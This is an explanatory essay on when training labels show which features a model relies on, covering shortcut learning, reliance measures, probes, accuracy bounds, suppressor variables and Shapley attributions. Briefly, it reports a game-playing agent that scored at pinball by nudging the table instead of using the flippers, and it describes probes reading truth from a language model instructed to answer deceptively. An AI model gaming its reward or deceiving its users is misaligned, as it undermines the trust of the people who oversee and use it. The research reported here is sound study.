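# When training labels tell us which features a model relies on

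## What does it mean for a model to rely on a feature?

In supervised learning, a common way of building AI systems, a computer adjusts a model until its outputs match the *labels*, which are answers that people have attached to a set of examples. For a photograph, the label might be "horse" or "car". A *feature* is a property of the input, such as the shape of the animal in the photograph, the colour of the grass behind it, or a line of text in the corner. People usually choose labels with one feature in mind, and once the model reproduces the labels, they may naturally conclude that it uses that feature too.

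That conclusion was wrong for a horse classifier built on Pascal VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined the classifier with an *attribution method*, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. On some horse pictures, the highest scores were in the lower left corner, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the output changed to "horse".

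The test score gave no hint of this, because the test pictures carried the tags as well. A second model, a deep neural network, scored 81.60 per cent average precision on horses against the first model's 80.45, and removing the tag left its output virtually unchanged. (The network had a head start from earlier training on a larger and more varied collection, which Lapuschkin and colleagues think explains part of the difference.)

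Here, it was wrong to infer that the model relies on feature F because it fits labels that depend on F. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar mistake, the "same strategy assumption", which is to infer that a system works like a human because it performs like one. The paper gives the example of rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint, and lost the ability when experimenters controlled for smell.

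### What the labels do in training

Labels affect a model only through the *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the label. Training changes the model's internal numbers in small steps to reduce the average loss over the examples. Two rules that produce the same outputs on those examples have the same loss, even if they use different features.

The examples come from a *training distribution*, the process that determines which inputs occur and how often. Designers normally set aside a random part of the data before training. This *held-out data* comes from the same distribution, so testing the model on it shows whether the model has merely memorised its training examples. The *support* of the distribution is the set of inputs, or combinations of features, that occur in it at all.

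A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows why the support matters. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures, but its accuracy fell to chance on new pictures with the shapes in other places, because it had learned a rule about location. A rule based on shape would also have worked in training, as would one that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Held-out accuracy cannot distinguish these rules because a picture that would, such as a star at the top left, is outside the support and therefore missing from the held-out set too.

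### Reliance as the effect of changing a feature

A model *relies* on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest of the input held fixed, changes the model's output. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turn this idea into a number. For each example, replace the value of F with the value from another example drawn independently. Leave the label and everything else alone, and compute the loss again. Then

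model reliance on F = (expected loss with F switched) ÷ (expected loss on the original data).

A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that scrambling F doubles the loss. One can take the difference instead of the ratio.

A cow-or-camel classifier makes a convenient example. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use it as a thought experiment: most cows in the photographs stand on green pasture, most camels in desert, and the network ends up sorting landscapes. Suppose there are 50 cows and 50 camels, with 45 of the cows on grass and 45 of the camels on sand. A model that goes by background alone gets 90 right. Now deal the backgrounds out again at random. The model gets about 50 right, its error rate has risen from 10 to 50 per cent, and its reliance on background is 5. A model that goes by shape gets the same answers as before. (If it makes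 no errors at all the ratio is zero over zero, which is one reason to prefer the difference.)

Reliance on a feature can also leave the loss unchanged. On a balanced set, where each animal appears on grass and on sand equally often, the background model is right half the time both before and after the switch. The ratio is therefore 1, although every answer still follows the background. Counting changed outputs does reveal the reliance, because about half the answers change, so it is worth measuring both the loss and the changed outputs.

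Fisher and colleagues point out that retraining a model without the feature and comparing its loss with the original's doesn't measure how much either model relies on the feature. If the landscape backgrounds were removed from the photographs, a retrained network might use shape instead and do just as well, even though the original relied on the backgrounds.

In a table of numbers, an experimenter can change a feature by changing its column. Photographs and scans have no column for "background" or "volume", and a clumsy edit may alter other features too. Jin, Dwyer and Fletcher (2024), in *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions*, address this with a generative model that sets one feature to the same value in every picture while keeping the pictures realistic. They first tested the method on pictures of ellipses in two classes that differed only in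 aspect ratio, so they knew which feature mattered. Giving every ellipse the same aspect ratio cut accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, about chance, while removing position or size left it between 0.75 and 0.81, close to the 0.79 that came from removing an arbitrary feature. They then tested a classifier that separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people using brain scans of the hippocampus, a region that shrinks in the disease. When they used the generative model to make all volumes equal, accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.53. When they changed the volume by editing the pixels directly, accuracy fell only to 0.77. The classifier was the same in both tests, so a reliance score depends partly on how the experimenter makes the edit.

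### Predictive, decodable, relied on

People often confuse three claims about a feature. The first is that the feature is *predictive*, meaning that it alone indicates the label in the training data. Its *predictivity* is how well it does so. The second is that the feature is *decodable*, meaning that a simple classifier, often called a probe, can identify it from the model's activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. The third is that the model relies on the feature. The cows and camels example shows that each claim can be true without the other two.

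If the engineers paint every background grey in the 100 photographs above before the network receives them, the background still predicts the animal in the original photographs, but the network has no access to it. The background is then neither decodable nor relied on. However, a probe tested on those 100 photographs could detect a cow shape in the activations, predict "grass", and be right nine times in ten. A fair check needs photographs in which the animal does not predict the background.

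Now suppose the engineers keep the backgrounds but collect photographs until each animal appears equally often on grass and sand, so that the background no longer predicts the animal. If the network classifies by shape, its activations may well still encode the colour of the ground, because nothing in training forces the network to discard it. A probe would then find the colour, but changing it would not change the network's answers. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports this pattern in networks that process sentences, which encoded grammatical properties that their task did not need.

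A network can rely on a feature that a probe cannot recover from its final score. Suppose the same balanced photographs are now labeled "at home" for a cow on grass or a camel on sand, and "out of place" for the other two combinations. Background alone predicts this label no better than chance, but a network that fits the labels must use it, and swapping the background flips every answer. A probe on the network's final score could not recover the background, because "at home" goes with grass as often as with sand. Some earlier layer must carry the information, but a simple classifier may or may not be able to read it there. A claim that a feature is or isn't decodable should therefore name the layer and the kind of probe.

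Research often establishes one of the three claims and suggests another. In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) trained classifiers on clinical speech recordings with all the speech cut out. On TORGO, a dataset for detecting the speech disorder dysarthria, one classifier scored 0.90 on the silent parts and 0.87 on the full audio, where 1 is perfect. On a Parkinson's dataset, the same method scored 0.46 on the silent parts and 0.74 on the full audio. The exact TORGO figures deserve little weight because the dataset has only 15 speakers, so a test on a fifth of them involves about three people. Even if the figures are accurate, they establish only predictivity, which here means that something in the room or the microphone correlates with the diagnosis. Jouaiti and Ma suspect that a classifier trained on the full recordings could be using the same noise, but testing this would require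 changing the noise under the speech.

In language models too, what a probe can decode may differ from what the model relies on. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines a probe that reads from the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whether a statement is true, while the prompt instructs the model to answer deceptively. Most of what the probe picked up was not what drove the model's answers. The researchers split the activations into thousands of components and ranked these twice, by their alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's True-or-False answer was to them. Only 22 components appeared in the top 200 of both lists. Deleting components from this overlap flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting components that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, which is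 still well above the 1 per cent for random components. When the researchers ranked components on half the data and tested on the other half, the gap between the overlap and the probe-only components narrowed to 12 against 8.5 per cent.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, measured all three quantities separately for traces that cameras and image compression leave in photographs. They computed how strongly the traces correlated with the subject of the picture, trained probes to read them from the network, and tested whether they affected its classifications. To test this effect, they compared accuracy when a test picture had the same compression as reference pictures of the right class and when it had the same compression as pictures of wrong classes. When they recompressed the training pictures to make compression correlate more strongly with the label, the probes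 did better and the effect on classification grew. In a second experiment, which used captions as labels and camera settings as the feature, the effect again grew with the correlation, but the probe results showed no clear trend, so someone with only those results might have missed the effect.

A model can also learn a feature before its labelled training begins. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that models trained without labels also often get right answers for the wrong reasons, and engineers build many classifiers on top of such models.

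### Shortcuts and conflict tests

The *intended feature* is the one the designers want the model to use. A *shortcut*, such as a source tag or the hospital an X-ray came from, is an unintended feature that predicts the label in training but not everywhere the model will be used. Both definitions depend on things outside the training data, namely what the designers want and where the model will be used. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a network could not infer from the training images of stars and moons which rule its designers intended.

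*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) defines a spurious feature more narrowly, as one that adds information about the label, beyond what the core feature provides, in training but not in use. This suits the paper's problem of predicting which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a given task. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the values does not affect their performance, but it cut the share of variation that the model explained (R²) from 0.85 to 0.23. The narrow definition would not count the horse tag as spurious if the animal's shape already settles whether a picture shows a horse, because the tag then adds no information. A classifier may still rely on the tag, so the broader definition is safer.

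A *conflict test* checks which of two features a model follows by using inputs where features that agreed in training point to different answers. The sports car with the horse tag was one such input, and a cow on a beach is another. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image recogniser. It labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows by the sea, its top labels included "water" and "beach", and "cow" was not in the top five. That test used only a few pictures, but in their main experiment, with automatic wildlife cameras, the error rate rose from 19 per cent at familiar locations to 41 per cent at new ones. This fits reliance on background, but camera angle and light also change with location, so it is weaker evidence than an edit to the background alone.

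A conflict test shows which feature determines a model's answer when two features disagree, but the other feature may still have some influence. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) therefore test the model on a grid of 900 inputs that evenly covers the combinations of two features, both agreeing and conflicting, and compare it with the statistically best classifier for the training data. When both features are imperfect clues, the best classifier may use both, so some reliance on a shortcut doesn't mean the model has fit the data poorly. They look for reliance beyond that of the best classifier and attribute it to *availability*, which is how easily a given learner extracts and uses a feature, regardless of how well the feature predicts the label.

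Reliance also varies from input to input. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the horse pictures by where the attribution scores fell, they found four patterns: a horse with its rider, a tag in an upright picture, a tag in a wide picture, and the hurdles and other elements of show jumping. Erasing tags does nothing to a picture that has none, so the classifier relies on the tag for only some horse pictures, and an average over the whole collection hides this variation. A claim about reliance should therefore specify the set of inputs and the change made to them.

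Reinforcement learning trains a system to act. In place of a label, it uses a *reward*, a number that scores the system's behaviour and determines how training updates its *policy*. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the system uses to choose its actions. One of the game-playing networks that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined earned very high scores at a pinball video game without using the flippers. It nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely.

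## When do the labels settle which features the model uses?

The labels show that a model relies on a feature when no rule that ignores the feature could match them as often as the model does. Suppose someone labels photographs "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin, then stamps a watermark on every photograph labelled "yes". Nothing in the original photographs predicts the label, so on new photographs labelled and stamped the same way, any rule that ignores the watermark will be right about half the time. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time must be using the watermark.

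### The accuracy bound

Let A be the ceiling for predictors that ignore a feature F, meaning the best accuracy that any of them can reach. Let a be the model's accuracy on held-out data. If a is greater than A, the model relies on F, because otherwise it would be one of the predictors that cannot exceed A. The difference also gives a minimum for how much it relies on F. If we resample F, dealing its values out again at random as Fisher and colleagues do to measure reliance, then

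accuracy lost by resampling F ≥ a − A.

We can prove this by giving every input the same value of F, such as "watermark present". The model's answers then depend only on the rest of the input, so its accuracy is at most A, the limit for any predictor that ignores F. The same holds if every input gets "watermark absent". Resampling assigns these values at random, regardless of the label or the rest of the input, so the accuracy afterwards is a weighted average of accuracies that are each at most A. The model's original accuracy was a, so it loses at least a − A.

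In the watermark example, A is 50 per cent and the model scores 90 per cent, so resampling the watermark must lower its accuracy by at least 40 points. The drop is exactly 40 points in this case, because any rule predicts coin tosses correctly half the time. At least 40 per cent of the model's answers must also change, since a right answer can only become wrong by changing.

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020) call this ceiling the "residual oracle predictiveness" in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*. They define a feature's importance as the gap between the ceiling and the best accuracy possible with all features. The gap is a property of the data, and a particular model may ignore an important feature altogether. But if a model reaches the best possible accuracy, its accuracy must fall by at least this gap when F is resampled.

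We can show that a model relies on several features at once. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, modified SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. They put one of three code words in the premise and one of three others in the hypothesis, and assigned a label to each of the nine combinations so that every word occurs once with every label. Neither word alone predicts the label, so a model that ignores either word can get at most a third of the labels right. If a model gets all nine combinations right, resampling either word lowers its accuracy by two thirds. The two losses add up to more than 100 per cent, so we can't read them as shares of the model's accuracy. The "at home" and "out of place" labels for cows and camels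 work the same way, so a model with accuracy above 50 per cent must rely on both the animal and the background.

### What the bound requires

The accuracy has to be measured on held-out data because networks can memorise labels that no feature predicts. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. One network still reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training pictures, but it scored 9.78 per cent on new ones, where guessing gets 10. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network learned 95.20 per cent of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labels on n examples, each described by d numbers. So even if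 the ceiling is 50 per cent, a perfect score on the training examples is no evidence that the model uses F.

A held-out score can also exceed the ceiling by luck. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) use the binomial distribution, which describes repeated tosses of a biased coin, to put an upper limit on this chance in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* If the ceiling is 50 per cent, a model that ignores F has about a 1 in 100 chance of getting at least nine of ten test pictures right. The chance of getting at least 90 of 100 right is around 10⁻¹⁷.

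A must also account for *proxies*, other parts of the input that reveal F. Suppose the program that stamps the watermark also saves the stamped photographs at a lower quality. The compression then identifies the "yes" pictures just as reliably as the watermark, and a predictor that ignores the watermark can be right every time. The inequality still holds, but A is now 100 per cent, so a score of 90 can't show whether the model uses the watermark. Proxies are easy to create by accident. Zhou and colleagues give the example of cutting a dog out of a picture to leave only the background, which leaves a dog-shaped hole.

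Finally, the bound requires a proof that the ceiling is no higher than the number used for A. We have one when the labels are random, because the coin tosses that set them had nothing to do with the pictures. Failed attempts to predict the labels can't prove this, however many there are. If the best predictor anyone has trained without F scores 60 per cent, A is at least 60 per cent, but it could be higher because a better predictor might exist.

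Estimating such a limit from what experts can do, or from the obvious clues, can set it far too low. Clinical experts cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021) reports networks that identified Black patients from chest X-rays with an AUC between 0.95 and 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random member of the group above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.) The obvious clues did not explain this result, since body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.52 to 0.55 and the patients' diseases gave 0.57 to 0.61.

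Researchers led by Dartmouth Health, a US hospital system, deliberately chose absurd targets. Medical Independent (2025) reports that their networks predicted from knee X-rays which patients avoid beer, with an AUC of 0.73, and which avoid refried beans, with an AUC of 0.63. Dartmouth Health says the predictions have no medical basis and that the models exploited unintended patterns in the data. Serena Booth, one of Zhou's co-authors, suggests in MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?* that such a pattern could be as hard to see as an image's resolution.

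With text, researchers often estimate the ceiling by training a model on part of the input. Feng and colleagues trained a language model on SNLI's hypotheses alone, and it scored 70.10 per cent, against 88.28 for a model that read both sentences. When they added just the last noun of the premise, the score rose to 74.6, although a person can't tell from the word "camera" whether "the young boy is crying" contradicts the missing premise. The ceiling for rules that use only such partial input is therefore at least 74.6 per cent, and nobody knows how much higher it is. So the difference between the first two scores can't all be credited to an understanding of how the sentences relate.

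A high ceiling doesn't prove that a model ignores the feature, either. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, also trained models on SNLI, and got 70 per cent accuracy from the hypothesis alone and 91 per cent from both sentences. They then rewrote the premises of 300 examples that a simpler model had got right, most of which were likely to contain giveaway wording. Each rewrite changed the correct label but left the hypothesis the same, so a model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answers. The model trained on both sentences did rely on the premise, though less reliably for some label changes than for others. It gave the new correct answer 76 to 90 per cent of the time for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42 per cent of the time for the sixth, from "neither" to "follows".

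### Datasets with a known answer

Zhou and colleagues used the bound to test attribution methods. Such a test is difficult on ordinary data because nobody knows which features the model uses. In an earlier test dataset, for example, dogs and birds appeared on backgrounds that matched the class perfectly, and the dataset's makers expected correct attributions to fall on the background. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on that dataset, it achieved high accuracy from the animal alone, the background alone, and both together, so its high accuracy did not prove that it needed the background.

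To get a proved ceiling, they first weaken the link between the pictures and the labels. In a dataset with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. Even a predictor that knows every original label now matches the new ones with probability r, or 1 − r if it reverses all its answers. The ceiling is therefore

A = max(r, 1 − r),

which is 50 per cent when r is 0.5. They then edit each picture according to its new label, for instance by stamping a watermark on one class. A model whose expected accuracy exceeds the ceiling must be using the edit.

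However, a model may use the absence of an edit. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a model can look only at the top and treat a missing watermark there as a sign of the second class. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution as correct if it falls anywhere an edit could have changed the picture.

Their main experiment used photographs of similar-looking bird species, with r at 0.5. They trained 100 networks, each on one of five edits: blurred surroundings, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise, or a watermark. Seventy of the networks scored above 95 per cent on test pictures, and these could hardly have been using the birds. Because the labels were random, putting a different photograph from the set under the same edit gives an equally typical picture, and the network is still right more than 95 per cent of the time.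 Its answers before and after the swap are each wrong less than 5 per cent of the time, so they differ in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Nearly all the attribution should therefore have fallen in the edited region.

None of the five attribution methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, putting 69 per cent of its attribution in the region on average. Random scores would have put 40 per cent there, because the region covered 40 per cent of the picture. The methods often did better when the clue was the presence of a watermark than when it was the absence of one. Zhou and colleagues also tracked the networks during training. The networks must have relied more on the edit as their accuracy rose, but the attribution scores rose only slightly or erratically, except for SHAP's scores with watermarks.

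They ran a similar test on *attention*, the weights some language models use to combine the words of a text. People sometimes interpret these weights as a measure of each word's importance. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The model scored over 97 per cent, which it could only do by using the articles. The articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and received 8.6 per cent of the attention. Their average share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3 per cent, still close to what random weights would give.

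Models that first select a few words and then classify the text from those words alone did better in the same test, and nearly all of them selected articles almost perfectly. In a harder version, the articles matched the label in only one half of each review. The models still selected almost nothing but articles, but some came from the uninformative half, which would have misled a reader about what determined the answer. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test an attribution method on a model that is certain to use a known feature before they apply it to the model they care about.

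### Matching the label probabilities

Accuracy depends only on which answer a model ranks first. Most classifiers also output a probability for each answer, and the usual training losses constrain these probabilities too. Suppose an event happens with probability p and a model outputs the probability x. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) defines a loss as *proper* if x = p gives the lowest expected loss, and *strictly proper* if every other x gives a higher expected loss.

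Squared error, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) calls the Brier score, is an example. The loss is (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it does not, so the expected loss is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on x, and the square is zero only when x equals p. Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label, is also strictly proper, and *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes it as a frequent choice for training neural networks. Counting errors is proper but not strictly proper, because the count depends only on whether x is above or below one half.

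The average loss over the training distribution adds up the expected loss on each input, weighted by how often the input occurs. A model flexible enough to set each output separately minimises this loss by matching the label probability on every input in the support. An input outside the support has zero weight, so the model's output there doesn't affect the loss.

Knowing that a model minimises a strictly proper loss can settle whether it relies on F when its accuracy cannot. If two inputs in the support differ only in F and have different label probabilities, the model must give them different outputs, so it relies on F. For example, suppose that among patients with some symptom, 90 per cent of smokers and 60 per cent of non-smokers have a disease. A model that answers "ill" for all of these patients makes as few errors as possible while ignoring smoking, so the accuracy bound cannot show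 that a model relies on smoking. But a model that minimises cross-entropy has to output 0.9 for the smokers and 0.6 for the non-smokers. If instead every combination of features occurs in training and F never changes the label probability when the other features are fixed, the minimising model does not rely on F.

In practice, training minimises the loss on a finite set of examples, which doesn't constrain the model's outputs on new inputs, even those from the same distribution. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same random labels but different random starting values. As training went on, the networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training pictures, but on new pictures they disagreed more and more, even as they grew more confident. Another 20 networks trained on the true labels disagreed little on new pictures.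 The training loss did not require them to agree there, so their agreement must depend on how the networks learn and on the regularities in the true labels.

### When two features always agree

Suppose that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, and that the label is the name of the animal. Let F be the animal's shape and G the background. Only two of the four combinations occur, and four rules fit them perfectly:

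| Picture | In training? | Shape (F) | Background (G) | Cow only if both agree (F and G) | Cow if either fits (F or G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | yes | cow | cow | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | yes | camel | camel | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand | no | cow | camel | camel | cow |
| Camel on grass | no | camel | cow | camel | cow |

If the answer depends only on these two features, these four rules are the only ones that fit, because each of the two empty cells can take either of two answers. If three features always agree, six of the eight combinations are empty and 64 rules fit. More photographs of the same two kinds would not rule any of them out, nor would a lower loss, since all the rules can reach the minimum.

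The accuracy bound gives the same result as the table. A predictor that ignores shape can be right every time by using the background, and one that ignores the background can use shape, so the ceiling is 100 per cent in both cases. However, F in the bound can also be a group of features. If nothing else in the photographs predicts the animal and the two animals are equally common, a predictor that ignores both shape and background is right half the time. A model that scores 90 per cent must therefore use at least one of them, and resampling the two together would lower its accuracy by at least 40 percentage points. Which rule training produces still depends on the learner.

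### When conflicts are rare

A few photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass are enough to settle which features the model uses if it matches the label probabilities exactly, because the training distribution then includes all four combinations of animal and background. But a model with a small overall error can still get many of these conflict cases wrong.

Suppose the labels follow shape, and 100 of 10,000 held-out photographs (1 per cent) are conflict cases, which distinguish shape from background. A model that gets all the ordinary photographs right and half of the conflict cases wrong makes 50 errors. Its overall error rate is 0.5 per cent, but it does no better than a coin toss on the conflict cases. In general, if conflict cases make up a share c of the data and the overall error rate is e, the error rate on conflict cases can be as high as e ÷ c (or 100 per cent, if that is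 smaller). In this example, guaranteeing at most 5 per cent errors on the conflict cases would require an overall error rate of at most 0.05 per cent.

The accuracy bound is also weak here. Background alone gets 99 per cent right, so a model that scores 99.5 per cent must rely on shape, but the bound shows only that resampling shape would lower its accuracy by at least half a point. If the two animals are equally common, a model that gives each a probability of one half has a cross-entropy of 0.693, and one that uses only the background, with 99 per cent confidence, has 0.056. Using the background alone therefore removes about 92 per cent of the training loss, which leaves little pressure on the model to do better.

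Networks trained on photographs of real faces show a similar gap between average accuracy and accuracy on conflict cases. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained networks to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Most of the blond people are women, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures, or 0.85 per cent, show blond men. Test accuracy was 94.8 per cent on average but 41.1 per cent in the worst of the four groups formed by hair colour and gender. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports 45 per cent accuracy on blond men, against an average above 90 per cent. We would expect these errors if the networks used gender as a clue, but a network may also do badly on a group simply because it has seen few examples of it.

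Sagawa and colleagues found that the networks classified at least 99.9 per cent of every group correctly in training, so they had fitted the rare conflict cases without learning a rule that worked on new ones. A strong penalty on large weights, which prevents a network from fitting every example, did not help by itself. Accuracy on the worst group fell to 40.4 per cent in training and 37.8 per cent in testing. The researchers then kept the penalty but trained the network to minimise the loss of whichever group had the highest loss, so that a rare group could count as much as a common one. Test accuracy on the worst group rose to 86.7 per cent, while average test accuracy fell from 95.8 to 93.5 per cent.

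## If a feature correlates with the label, does the model rely on it?

A model can ignore a feature that correlates perfectly with the label. For example, if every cow in the training images stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can still tell the animals apart by shape alone. A model can also rely on a feature that has no correlation with the label, and sometimes it must do so to fit the labels.

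### Suppressor variables

Suppose one sensor measures a signal z but also picks up a disturbance d, while a second sensor picks up only the disturbance. The signal and the disturbance are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, and the label is the signal:

y = z, x₁ = z + d, x₂ = d.

x₂ has zero correlation with y, so x₂ alone is useless for predicting y. But the best linear model is x₁ − x₂, which equals z and so reproduces the label exactly. Statisticians call x₂ a *suppressor variable* because the model uses it to suppress the noise in x₁.

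Without x₂, the best linear model is x₁/2. Its error is (z − d)/2, which has half the variance of y, so dropping x₂ and refitting reduces the explained variance from 100 to 50 per cent. The error is larger if we keep the model x₁ − x₂ and randomly shuffle the values of x₂. It is then the difference between two independent disturbances, which has twice the variance of y, so always predicting the average of y would be more accurate.

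The second sensor helps because x₂ is informative once we know x₁. If two readings of x₁ are equal, the one with the smaller disturbance must contain the larger signal. *cc-Shapley* (2026) treats this as *collider bias*, where two independent causes become associated once we hold their common effect fixed.

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) describe a disease that is equally common in men and women but whose marker has a different normal level in each sex. Say the marker is 10 in healthy men and 12 in healthy women, and the disease adds 2. A reading of 12 then means either a sick man or a healthy woman, so an accurate model has to use the patient's sex. A doctor who sees that the model uses sex might wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

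A watermark can also be a suppressor. The source tag on the horse pictures predicted the label, but *Feature salience* (2026) considers a watermark that is unrelated to the label and overlaps the object in the picture. The best model might use that watermark to subtract its effect from the object.

### What weights and attributions mean

Brain researchers often train a linear model to tell two mental states apart and then look for the measurement channels with large weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that these channels may not carry the signal. In one example, the two states differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated, and the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The correlation with the label is 0.83 for the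 first channel, 0.04 for the second and 0.92 for the weighted combination. A surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

Haufe and colleagues address this by computing the covariance between each channel and the model's output, which they call an *activation pattern*. In the sensor example the output is z, so the covariance is positive for x₁ and zero for x₂. They tested the method on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, where they knew which channels contained the signal. The model's weights correlated at only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalizing large weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty, while the activation patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99.

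However, the weights did describe the model correctly. In the sensor example, raising x₂ by one lowers the output by one, so the model relies on x₂ even though the activation pattern is zero there. The pattern shows where the signal appears in the data, which is what the surgeon needs, but not which features the model uses.

The same distinction matters for attribution methods. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores that popular methods give to a suppressor. Most of the methods give it a nonzero score, including gradients, SHAP and permutation importance, which scrambles a feature and measures the rise in loss. Activation patterns and a few other methods that use the correlations in the data give it a score of zero.

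Wilming and colleagues regard the non-zero scores as a fault, because they call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the label. If we want to know what the model relies on, a non-zero score is correct. But *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that such scores make attributions harder to use. An expert who sees that a model uses a feature unrelated to the disease can't simply reject the model, because the best possible model might use that feature too.

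### Exclusive-or

In the sensor example, x₁ alone still explained half the variance. Now suppose two features are each present half the time, independently, and the label is "yes" if exactly one of them is present. This label is an *exclusive-or* of the features. Like the "at home" and "out of place" labels for cows and camels, it can't be predicted from either feature alone, but a model that fits it must rely on both. The best linear model gives both features zero weight and always outputs the average, and screening features by their individual correlations with the label would discard both.

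Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, trained small networks on a similar task. Each input was a sequence of ten numbers. The label depended on whether the first two numbers were the same, but a 2 anywhere in the sequence reversed it. In a comparison task, the 2 had no effect on the label. The researchers varied how strongly the presence of a 2 correlated with the label in the training data, and used a probe to look for it in the networks' activations. In the task where a 2 reversed the label, the probe could easily detect it at every strength of correlation, including zero. In the comparison task, the 2 became harder to detect as the correlation weakened.

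### Duplicated features

Now suppose that x₁ and x₂ both equal y. A linear model fits perfectly whenever its two weights add up to 1, so the labels don't determine how the weight is divided. Many training methods add a penalty on the weights, and the division then depends on that penalty. *Ridge regression* splits the weight equally because it penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.5 for an equal split and 1 if one feature gets everything. With k identical features, each gets 1/k of the weight that one would get alone, as *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies* explains. The *lasso* penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for every split without negative weights, so it may put all the weight on either feature. *eNetXplorer* notes that the lasso can also pick one feature arbitrarily from a group of features that are correlated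 but not identical.

These models give the same outputs on the training data but rely on x₁ to different degrees. (We ignore the slight shrinkage in total weight that both penalties cause.) If we resample x₁ alone, the ridge model's squared error rises from zero to half the variance of y. The lasso model's error rises to twice the variance if its weight is on x₁, and stays at zero if its weight is on x₂. If we give both copies the same new random value, the error is twice the variance for all three models. So a feature can correlate perfectly with the label whether the model relies on it heavily, moderately or not at all.

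### True to the model or true to the data

*Shapley values*, which SHAP estimates, divide a model's output among its features. The method reveals the features of an input one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages over all possible orders. To compute an expected output, it must fill in the features not yet revealed. *Interventional* values fill them in with random draws made regardless of the revealed features, while *conditional* values use only draws consistent with the revealed features.

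The two can differ even for a model as simple as f = x₁. Suppose again that x₂ is a copy of x₁, that both have mean zero, and that both equal 1 in the input we want to explain.

| Features revealed | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional column, revealing x₁ always adds 1 and revealing x₂ adds nothing, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. In the conditional column, whichever feature is revealed first adds 1 because it also reveals the other, so each gets 0.5 even though the model never uses x₂.

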